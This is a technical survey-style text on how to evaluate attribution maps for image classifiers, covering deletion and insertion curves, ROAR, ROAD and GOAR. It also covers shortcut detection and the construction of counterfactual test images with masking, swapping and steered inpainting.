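Control masks show whether an infill disturbs the classifier, but not whether an attribution map ranks the regions correctly. Nobody knows the true ranking for an ordinary classifier, so researchers check maps indirectly. Some remove the top-ranked pixels and measure how the classifier's score changes, while others build cases where they know the true ranking.

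### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such scores along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map, and plots the class score against the share of the picture removed. With a good map, the class score falls early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the class score rise early and gives a large area.

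For the dog picture with its three equal regions, each curve has four points. The score starts at 0.9, then is 0.9 after deleting the head, 0.1 after also deleting the body, and 0.1 after also deleting the grass. The area under this curve is the average height of its three segments, (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5.

| Order in the map | Deletion scores | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion scores | Insertion area (higher is better) |
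|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Head, grass, body | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Grass, head, body | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The two tests give different results for the middle row. The head is sufficient on its own, so this map gets a perfect insertion score even though it wrongly ranks grass above the body. Its deletion score is as bad as that of the map that starts with grass.

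*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a different conflict on real pictures. Deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours spread-out maps such as those from RISE. The paper prefers deletion because insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the original. But its own method also does best on deletion, so it is safer to look at both curves.

### Grading removal by removal

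The deletion and insertion tests both need something to fill the missing regions. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour, because a classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from the rest of the image. For insertion, they start with a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region on a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon.

Removal-based methods make their maps by removing pixels, and the deletion test scores those maps by removing pixels again. If both steps use the same infill, both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that blacking out the grass lowers the "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.4 only because the black strip resembles something else. The score stays at 0.4 when the head is black too, and falls to 0.1 when everything is. Occlusion with black then ranks the grass first, and a deletion test with black gives that map an area of 0.43,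 which is better than the correct map's 0.50. With an infill that has no such side effect, the grass-first map has an area of 0.77 and the correct map has 0.50, so the correct map scores better.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own test with CA-GAN. Changing the infill reveals such errors only if the new infill doesn't have the same side effect. The infill can also affect the result so much that the map makes no difference, as in Jain and colleagues' removal test on a ResNet, where a random ranking did as well as LIME's.

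### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to take the infill out of the result by making it familiar to the network. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
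3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet pictures and 0.5% when researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than lost information.

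Retraining also changed the ranking of methods. Three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, seemed to find important pixels without retraining, but with it they all did worse than a random ranking of pixels on three collections of pictures. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did no better. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, far outperformed the random ranking.

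Hooker and colleagues did not test the removal-based methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR with extremal perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that extremal perturbations were among the best methods. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

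ROAR takes a lot of computation, because testing eighteen methods at five removal levels, with five runs each, requires training 450 networks for each dataset. It also evaluates a map of one network by training another. If the original network relies only on a dog's head, a correct map will mark the head for removal, but the new network can learn to use the body and stay accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features can be redundant and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at higher levels of removal. Such a drop would show the level at which the last copy of the information was removed, but not which copy the original network used.

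### How the shape of the mask gives the label away

A second, less obvious flaw in ROAR is that the painted-over region can itself reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct map marks the object, and ROAR paints it over. The retrained network can then use the position of the painted patch to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map scores poorly.

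Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the masks reveal. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixels from the pictures. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. They express the problem in terms of mutual information I, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered picture x′,

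I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information about the class from the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered picture. With a flat infill, anyone can tell from the picture which pixels were masked, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

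This leak may also explain why gradient maps did worse than random ones in ROAR. A mask that follows the object contains a hint of the class, unlike a random mask.

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill in the removed pixels in a way that hides the mask. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for those that share an edge with it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If the neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging. The test that uses this infill without retraining is called ROAD, for remove-and-debias.

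To see whether the new infill made results more consistent, the researchers ranked eight gradient-based methods in several ways and computed the rank correlation between the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
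| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a flat colour replaced the removed pixels, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods if the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first if the least important were. With the new infill, it ranked first in both cases. Skipping the retraining cut the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The agreement between the two removal orders usefully shows that ROAD's rankings depend less on arbitrary settings, but both tests could still share an error.

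### Blurring a map improves its grade

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found an error of that kind. They blurred finished maps and graded them again. Blurring uses neither the network nor the picture, so it cannot add information about what the network relies on. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Another simple filter, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, did almost as well.

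Compact masks destroy more of a picture than scattered ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28%. Neither mask depended on the network. Across unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in the ROAR results.

Even without blurring, maps can get a better ROAR score when they stop depending on the model. In a simple example, each picture has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first. Depending on the model, a map names the first pixel as important for half of the pictures and the second for the rest. After ROAR removes the named pixel, a new network can still reach 75% accuracy. If every map is replaced with one that always names the first pixel, regardless of the model, accuracy falls to 50%, which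 is a better ROAR score.

The same cause may explain some of the success of the squared SmoothGrad maps, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these maps tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each map along with its grade, but they do not advise against ROAR or ROAD. It is better to compare a map with random blocks than with scattered random pixels, which are too easy to beat.

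### GOAR: moving the picture instead of masking it

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to masks altogether. A pixel keeps all its information until the moment of removal, so ROAR cannot distinguish two maps that rank the same important pixels in a different order if accuracy falls only when all of them have gone. GOAR treats the map as a direction in which to change the picture:

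1. Subtract the map from the picture, which weakens the marked features gradually.
2. Add some noise and let a diffusion model remove it, so that the result looks like an ordinary picture again.
3. Retrain on the changed pictures and count how many test pictures the network has misclassified at any strength of the change so far.

Park and colleagues tested the metrics on artificial data by mixing the known correct features with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD scored all the versions the same, while GOAR gave better scores to those with less noise. On three collections of small images, ROAR and ROAD barely separated the attribution methods and scored them all below random. GOAR separated them, with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad at the top. Without the diffusion step, GOAR also scored every method below random, because subtracting the maps left patterns that the new network could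 use to identify the class.

GOAR agreed closely with known answers in a standard benchmark, but on tabular data rather than images. GOAR may also favour gradients, because a gradient is the direction in which a score changes fastest. A region score such as LIME's measures how much a superpixel matters, not whether its pixels should become lighter or darker, so subtracting it from an image has no clear meaning. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them, as it usually is for testers.

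### Inpainting towards the second-ranked class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* again uses masks but requires a specific change of label. If a network's second choice for a picture of a dog is "wolf", Stable Diffusion repaints the patches the map ranks highest, using the prompt "wolf". The map succeeds only if the network then labels the picture "wolf", so a change to any other label, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. The test repeats this with 10 to 50% of the picture repainted. It uses only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw well enough for the network to recognise, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for a ResNet-50.

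The researchers measured how far the average grade of real methods lay from that of a random map, after rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1:

| Infill used for grading | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

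The ranking changed for all three convolutional networks. SmoothGrad ranked first with the older infills, but in the new test the top method was either Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer, or a related method called FullGrad. This is probably because SmoothGrad's maps are scattered, and scattered holes disrupt a convolutional network's predictions wherever they are in the image.

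One part of the test is circular, however, because the method under test draws the maps used to weight its own successes. The test weights each success by the share of the top-ranked pixels for "wolf" in the new picture that lie in the repainted area or were already top-ranked for "wolf" before the repainting. If a method always marked the centre of the picture, the test would repaint the centre, the method would mark it again, and the success would get full weight. Repainting the centre would probably also change many labels, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Comparison with the random baseline would not expose this problem, because that baseline consists of scattered pixels.

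Twenty-two people also compared competing maps, and they overwhelmingly preferred those that the new test ranked higher. This is evidence that the maps look convincing, but not that they are accurate, because people cannot see what a network relies on. If a network relied on snow to recognize a bear, people would probably still prefer the map that marks the bear.

No method ranks first in all of these tests. SmoothGrad does worse than random in ROAR, ties for first in GOAR, and drops from first place when Stable Diffusion replaces simpler infills. Some of this variation is because the experiments used different networks and images, but a good score on one test is still weak grounds for trusting a method on a new classifier.

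### Planted features and synthetic scenes

Another approach is to create a network that relies on a known feature. An experimenter adds a mark to the training pictures of one class, trains a network, and checks that adding the mark to other pictures makes the network assign them to that class. A good map of a marked picture should then highlight the mark. Sun and colleagues used a version that needs no training for DeepCover, pasting part of a red panda into unrelated pictures.

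The test is more demanding if the strength of the model's reliance varies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of CIFAR-10 training pictures. As that share grew, a larger proportion of the top-ranked 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. A method that just highlights anything conspicuous would put about the same proportion there each time.

Synthetic scenes avoid the infill problem because an experimenter can redraw the whole picture without the removed part. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, lets the experimenter do this with a beak or a wing. But a bird without a beak may still be unlike anything in the training pictures, unless those pictures include such birds.

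### Randomising the weights

A map should depend on what the network has learned. The simplest test is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, make the map again and compare the two maps. If the object is still clearly visible, the map reflects the picture or the network's design. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others found that some gradient-based methods fail this test.

Removal-based methods use only the network's outputs, so they should pass this test more easily, but their maps can still mislead. LIME's superpixels follow object edges whatever the weights are, so a map coloured by superpixel can look meaningful even when its values are noise. Many programs also stretch each map to the full colour range, which makes tiny random values look strong. It is better to compare the raw scores. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map may still highlight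 the wrong region.

### Can a map reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

In tests with planted features, the experimenter knows where to look, unlike a real tester. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens without that knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on one of these shortcuts if adding it moved more than 85% of other pictures into the matching class, and as clean if every shortcut moved fewer than 10%.

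They compared maps with a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance and more than 0.75 means strong. For the tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on a tagged picture, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
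| Shortcut network and clean network on an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods find a visible tag, but the second shows that they highlight it nearly as much when the network ignores it. The third row is harder to interpret. Low values mean that the two networks' maps differ, but the maps of two clean networks might differ too. A tester also normally has only one network, so can't make this comparison. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

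In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for use. Those who did not know about the shortcut gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 when they saw explanations and 4 when they saw only predictions. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it. Among those who knew about the shortcut, only the people using TCAV rejected the network, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

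Adebayo and colleagues did not test any removal-based methods. Some of their result must still apply to these methods, because covering parts of an untagged X-ray cannot reveal that a network relies on tags. False alarms should be rarer, because covering a tag changes the score of a network that does not rely on tags only if the infill affects it.

Later work has weakened the finding in one respect. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones for each planted mark, then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds apart using their integrated-gradients maps. This detector was right about networks it had not seen 72 to 83% of the time for one collection of simple shapes and 99 to 100% for another. In the second collection, it succeeded even on unmarked pictures from unrelated classes, where people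 could see nothing suspicious. The maps therefore contain information about the shortcut. But the detector learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut, and a tester who doesn't suspect the shortcut would not have those networks.

More practical attempts combine the maps of many pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* adds up attributions by named segment, such as "sky" or "water", so it could miss a shortcut that the segmentation has no name for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) deals with cues that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, but the auditor has to name the attribute first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses unknown cues that vary from picture to picture, and tests whether intervening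 on the regions it finds changes a network's performance.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, concludes that shortcuts, particularly complex ones, remain difficult to find with standard explanation tools. The evidence so far supports using maps of many pictures to identify suspected shortcuts, then testing each one directly. A handful of maps with nothing odd in them is not evidence that a network is free of shortcuts.

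### Why a match with the object's box proves little

Many papers grade maps by how much they overlap with a box that people drew around the object. Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen both report localisation errors based on this overlap. The pointing game is a simpler version that counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that recognises a car by the road, so a correct map marks the road and loses points for it. For the classifier that identifies polar bears by snow, a perfect map would score zero, while a program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier would score well. Chang and colleagues use the share of a map outside the box as a measure of artefacts, which would count every real use of the background as an error.

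*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes how other researchers use the same overlap to detect shortcuts. They assume the map is correct, so if it marks the background, they conclude that the network is at fault. Papers that grade maps make the opposite assumption. Overlap alone can't distinguish a faulty network from a faulty map, so it is evidence about a map only if the tester has established by other means that the network relies on the object, for example with a planted feature.

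### A minimum set of checks

Four checks cover the main ways in which a map can mislead a tester. The first two need only the network's outputs.

| Check | What to do | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Another infill | Draw deletion and insertion curves with an infill of a different kind from the one that made the map | The ranking may come from the infill. Do not choose test regions from it until the cause is clear |
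| Comparison maps | Grade random blocks, a central square and the maps of other pictures in the same way | If they do as well, either the map is uninformative or the infill swamps the result. Control masks can tell which |
| Random weights | Make the map again with an untrained copy of the network and compare the raw scores | If the maps look alike, the map describes the picture or the method. Discard it |
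| Planted feature | Train one copy with a visible mark tied to one class and one without, and map marked pictures with both | If the first map misses the mark, a clean-looking map is no reassurance. If the second highlights it, a highlighted region is not yet a suspect |

Maps of other pictures make good comparisons because they are as smooth and compact as the map under test but belong to the wrong picture. With 100 pictures, ten steps per curve, two infills and five comparison maps per picture, the deletion curves take 12,000 calls to the network, and the insertion curves take another 12,000.

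A tester who cannot retrain the network can instead paste a piece of a known object into unrelated pictures, keep those where the label changes to that object, and see whether the map misses the piece. To check for false alarms, the tester can paste in something that leaves the network's label and score unchanged. The map should then give it a value close to zero.

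## Building counterfactual test cases from regions

Once a map has passed such checks, a tester can use its regions to build test cases. A counterfactual test case consists of an image with one chosen region changed and a test oracle, which states what the classifier should predict for that image.

### The procedure

1. Pick seed images that the classifier labels correctly, several for each class. If it already mislabels the seed, a later error may have nothing to do with the edit.
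2. Obtain a region, either from a search such as BEN, SEDC or FIDO or by choosing something suspicious by hand.
3. Decide whether the region belongs to the labelled object. Outline the object, by hand or with a segmentation program, and measure how much of the region lies inside the outline.
4. Choose the edit. It should change one thing only, so replacing the snow and brightening the picture are two separate tests.
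5. Write down the expected output.
6. Check that the edited picture is valid, meaning that it looks like something the classifier could meet in use and that the expected output is right for it.
7. Run the classifier on the seed, on the edited picture and on a control, which has the same kind of edit but without the change under test.
8. Record the seed, the mask, the editing tool with its settings and random seed, the expected output, the result of the validity check, and all labels and scores.

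The tester checks that the picture is valid before running the classifier because they may look harder for flaws after a failure than after a pass. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a paper on removing shortcuts with automatic edits, describes the same bias in programs that accept or reject edits. If such a program tends to reject valid edits that change the prediction, the remaining edits make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

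### How the region determines the expected output

If the region lies entirely in the background, the label should stay the same. A stricter rule also limits how far the score may drop.

If the region covers the whole object and the edit removes it, the original label is no longer correct. A classifier with a fixed list of labels must return one of them even for a picture of an empty field, so the tester can usually check only that it doesn't return the old label. Replacing the object with one from another class gives a more specific test, because the tester knows what the new label should be.

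The expected label is harder to decide when a region covers part of the object. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car without headlights, where the label "car" is still right because the tyres and windscreen are enough to recognise it. Likewise, a person can still recognise the seal with its whiskers covered, so its label should stay, even though the whiskers alone were sufficient for a classifier. But the two segments that SEDC removed near the chihuahua's nose may have made the breed hard for people to tell as well. If people disagree about the label of the edited picture, it has no expected output, and the tester should drop it.

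Some pictures need extra care. Removing one of two dogs should leave the label "dog" in place. A label such as "seashore" describes the surroundings rather than a separate object within them. If a picture shows both a volcano and a seashore, either label is correct, so switching between them after a small edit isn't necessarily a mistake by the classifier.

### A polar bear on snow

Suppose two networks both label a photograph "polar bear" with a score of 0.95. One recognises the bear and the other relies mainly on the snow. A search on the second network returns a patch of snow as a sufficient region. This suggests a background test, in which the tester replaces the snow and expects the label to stay "polar bear". In the matching object test, the tester removes the bear, keeps the snow and expects any other label.

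| Edit | Expected label | Bear network | Snow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass from another photograph replaces the snow | polar bear | polar bear 0.90, pass | Samoyed 0.55, fail |
| Black squares cover half of the snow | polar bear | jigsaw puzzle 0.50, false failure | jigsaw puzzle 0.60, fail |
| An inpainter fills the background with new snow | polar bear | polar bear 0.94, pass | polar bear 0.94, false pass |
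| Snow replaces the bear | not polar bear | mountain 0.40, pass | polar bear 0.70, fail |
| A black patch covers the bear exactly | not polar bear | black bear 0.60, pass | black bear 0.50, false pass |
| An inpainter paints another bear into the gap | not polar bear | polar bear 0.85, false failure | polar bear 0.92, fail |

Only the grass and the snow that replaces the bear distinguish the two networks. With each of the four bad infills, both networks get the same verdict. The black squares make even the sound network fail because they look like a puzzle. The new snow lets the faulty network pass because it leaves the shortcut in the picture. The black patch also lets it pass, because a dark shape with a bear's outline is evidence for a different label. With the repainted bear, "polar bear" is the right answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

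Anyone looking at the edited pictures would reject all four. The pasted grass needs another check because it may have left a visible seam around the bear. A suitable control is to paste in snow from another photograph, using the same mask. If this lowers the snow network's score only from 0.95 to 0.93, the seam did not change the label. Alavi calls such a control a placebo and requires it to use the same operation as the edit, since any large edit can shift a classifier's output.

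### Swapping in a region from another class

Masking is the quickest edit, but the table shows how easily it misleads, so it is better for finding regions than for testing them. Inpainting works well for removing an object. A third option is to fill the region with content from an image of a different class.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, search for the smallest such swap that changes the label. They start with a query picture and a "distractor" picture, which the network assigns to another class. The convolutional layers turn each picture into a grid of cells, and the search works on these grids:

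1. Replace one cell of the query with one cell of the distractor, run the remaining layers and note the score of the distractor's class.
2. Repeat this for every pair of cells and keep the best swap.
3. Continue with further swaps until the network gives the distractor's label.

The new grid is (1 − a) ⊙ F + a ⊙ PF′, where F is the original image's grid, F′ is the distractor's grid, a is 1 for each replaced cell and 0 elsewhere, and P rearranges the cells of F′. This is the masking equation with the infill taken from the distractor.

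For a VGG-16 that recognises 200 bird species, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so the first swap requires 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials. The label changed after an average of 5.3 swaps (11% of the grid) when the two species were similar, and after 7.4 (15%) when Goyal and colleagues chose the second species at random. The chosen cells lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time. When the researchers tried different distractor pictures of the same species, the first swap changed the same cell of the query in 78% of cases. With distractors of different species, this fell to 42%, as one would expect if each species differs from the query's species in different features.

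The swaps also help explain mistakes. The network had labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. The search copied in a red spot from another blackbird, which suggests the network had lacked that evidence.

These swaps take place inside the network, so they don't yet produce test pictures. Goyal and colleagues show composite pictures only as illustrations, and some look wrong because the two birds have different poses. In one, long legs replace a bird's head. The two swapped cells showed the same part of the body only 20% of the time. Each cell also contains information from an area of the picture much larger than its place in the grid. A tester therefore has to make the swap in the picture itself, using a distractor in a similar pose, and run the whole network on the result. The expected label is clear if the tester replaces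 the whole bird, but not if only the beak comes from another species.

### Letting the classifier steer an inpainter

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*, generate the new content instead of copying it. They object to earlier methods that could alter the whole picture. One of these changed a classifier's label from "jay" to "bulbul", but it altered the bird's head and feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Their method, RCSB, looks for a picture x′ that meets two conditions:

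- z ⊙ x′ = z ⊙ x, so every pixel outside the region keeps its value
- the classifier gives x′ a target label chosen in advance

RCSB uses an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that starts from a damaged picture rather than from pure noise. It fills the region in 100 steps. At each step:

1. The inpainter estimates the finished picture from the current, still noisy one.
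2. The classifier scores that estimate, and its gradient shows how to alter the region to raise the score of the target label.
3. The program moves the region slightly in that direction and then takes the next step towards the estimate.

A simpler version, in which the classifier scored the noisy picture itself, produced unrealistic fills because the classifier had never seen such pictures in training. Its Fréchet inception distance (lower is more realistic) was 46.4 on about 2,000 pictures of zebras and sorrel horses. Scoring the estimated finished picture instead reduced this to 27.5, and smoothing the gradient from step to step reduced it further to 23.1. Dividing every gradient by the size of the first one then reduced it to 20.2, and starting with a partly noisy copy of the original content reduced it to 16.1.

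To find a region automatically, Sobieski and colleagues compute integrated gradients, add up the absolute scores in small square cells and select the highest-scoring cells. With a region covering 10% of the picture, RCSB changed the label from "zebra" to "sorrel" or the reverse in 94.7% of pictures. It succeeded in every picture for two other pairs, cheetahs and cougars, and Egyptian and Persian cats. For zebras and sorrels, the distance was 8.0, against 33.1 for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage may come from the measure, which favours methods that leave most pixels unchanged.

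RCSB also changed the label in 88 to 97% of cases when the regions were random shapes, chosen without using the classifier and covering 10 to 20% of the picture. A successful edit therefore shows what can make the classifier assign the new label, but is only weak evidence that the region mattered to the old one. In one picture, tiger markings on either a cat's paws or its snout were enough to produce the label "tiger".

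Those cat pictures have no expected output, because nobody can say what a cat with a tiger's snout should be called. Testers can use RCSB if they restrict it to the background, since the original label then stays correct unless the inpainter adds an object of the target class. These tests are worst cases, so the failure rate will be higher than with ordinary background changes. The inpainter works less well once the region exceeds about 40 to 45% of the picture, and the background is often larger than that.

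### Why a steered edit can be adversarial

Steering uses the gradient of the classifier under test, as an adversarial attack does. Many tiny changes can add up to a new label, as with an unsmoothed mask. A region covering 10% of a 224 by 224 picture still contains about 15,000 colour values, so each change can be too small for a person to notice.

Confining the edit to a region leaves fewer values that the search can exploit and rules out changes elsewhere as the cause of the new label. An adversarial pattern can still appear inside the region. To prevent this, RCSB relies on the inpainter to pull the fill towards natural-looking content, and reduces the classifier's influence in the last steps, where the fine detail appears.

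The restriction also leaves the cause partly uncertain. Sobieski and colleagues point out that a new feature, such as a red eye on a bird, may affect the label only in combination with something already in the picture. The classifier may also rely on a shortcut that the edit did not change.

They also argue against using general image generators such as Stable Diffusion for explanations. Stable Diffusion learned from five billion pictures and the classifiers from about one million, so it may add things that the classifiers have never seen. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain what a classifier has learned. It matters less in testing, because a classifier in use will also encounter things that were absent from its training data, and mislabeling a realistic picture of them is still an error.

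Testing the edited pictures on a second classifier can help detect adversarial edits. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) reports the share of successful edits that also change the second classifier's label. A low share can mean that the edits exploit quirks of one network. In a background test, however, it can also mean that only the classifier under test has learned the shortcut, which is the fault the tester is looking for. Looking at the pictures can help distinguish the two, since a shortcut is plausible if the background has visibly changed from snow to grass, while an edit that leaves the picture looking the same is probably adversarial. Shifting the picture by a pixel or two is another quick check, because it disrupts many adversarial patterns.

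### How people edit misclassified pictures

Machine-made edits tend to be small because many methods look for the smallest change that works. The best-known of these, Min-Edit, minimises

(s(x′) − p)² + λ × Σ|x − x′|

where s(x′) is the score of the desired class, p is the score it should reach, and the sum is the total change in the pixels.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) report two studies in which people explained misclassified handwritten digits and simple doodles by showing how the pictures would have to differ. The researchers compared the results with those of Min-Edit and three methods that also try to keep the picture realistic. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal edits, and their pictures were closer to typical examples of the other class.

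The human approach is better for tests in which the label should change. A picture that has barely crossed the boundary between "4" and "9" may look like either digit, so the tester cannot say what the right answer is, as they could with a clear "9". Minimal edits are more useful for discovering what a classifier is sensitive to, before anyone writes a test. The evidence comes from line drawings, though, and people may edit photographs differently.

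### Test generators from software engineering

Software engineers have built many test input generators, which automatically produce misclassified pictures. Most make a small change without choosing a region, and assume that the correct label stays the same. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) checked that assumption with 364 human assessors.

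They compared a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Each makes a picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The search starts with the vector of a correctly classified picture and creates 25 variants. It keeps those in which the expected class has the smallest lead over the next-highest class, then combines and alters them, repeating this until the classifier makes a mistake or 250 rounds have passed. Two assessors then said what each misclassified picture showed, or that it showed nothing from the task.

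The table gives the share of misclassified pictures that were valid and still showed the original class, for the larger of two step sizes. The house numbers are from SVHN and the small photographs are from CIFAR-10.

| Task | Autoencoder (%) | GAN (%) | Diffusion model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 44 | 14 |
| House numbers | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Small photographs of ten classes | 10 | 7 | 43 |
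| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64 | 27 | 53 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60 | 44 | 86 |

Over both step sizes, 634 of 1,819 apparent failures (about 35%) met both conditions. The true share may be somewhat higher, because these percentages count a picture as unconfirmed if the two assessors disagreed about its validity. The autoencoder's good results on ImageNet are based on few pictures, since the classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bear pictures to begin with.

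The low figures are partly a result of how the search works. Suppose a generator makes 100 variants of a teddy bear picture and 10 of them no longer show a bear. A perfect classifier would label the other 90 correctly and would not label those 10 as teddy bears, so every failure the search reports would be false. The share of reported failures that are false therefore rises as the classifier improves, unless someone checks the pictures.

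In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four other tools on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet. They measured how often each tool caused errors and how far its pictures differed from the originals, but neither kind of measure shows whether the correct label has changed. One of the tools, SinVAD, uses an autoencoder that they could not adapt to ImageNet.

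### Changing one feature at a time

Detect, the tool by Chen and colleagues, addresses the label problem by changing a single feature and asking whether that feature matters for the task. It works with StyleGAN, a generator with thousands of adjustable channels, many of which control one visible attribute, such as the shape of the eyebrows. The procedure resembles the one for regions:

1. Generate a picture and use gradients to find the channels that most affect the class logit.
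2. Change each of these channels by a fixed amount and keep those that lower the logit by more than 40%.
3. Show a vision-language model the original, the changed picture and a map of the difference, and ask whether the relevant attribute has changed. A majority vote over several pictures decides.
4. If the feature is irrelevant, report the drop as a fault. If it is relevant, adjust the change until the label flips, and have the vision-language model assign the correct label to the new picture.

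Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two networks that recognise glasses with over 99% accuracy. For a fully trained ResNet50, 329 of 415 influential changes were relevant to the task, compared with 55 of 168 for a vision transformer in which they had trained only the last layers. The ResNet50 responded to irrelevant details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer responded more to lighting and face width.

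These counts depend on the vision-language model's judgement, which may not be stable. The published numbers of relevant and irrelevant channels add up to 104 for the ResNet50 and 95 for the transformer, but the study covered only 94 and 60 channels, so some channels probably counted as both. The 40% rule is also strict, because a feature can count as a fault without coming close to changing a label. For example, if a logit falls from 10 to 6, the confidence only drops from 0.99995 to 0.998.

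Detect found a test in about 1.3 seconds for the glasses task, while Mimicry, an earlier tool that changes many features at once, took 97 seconds. Detect's pictures also stayed closer to the originals. For a car detector, however, Mimicry came closer to the point where the output changes.

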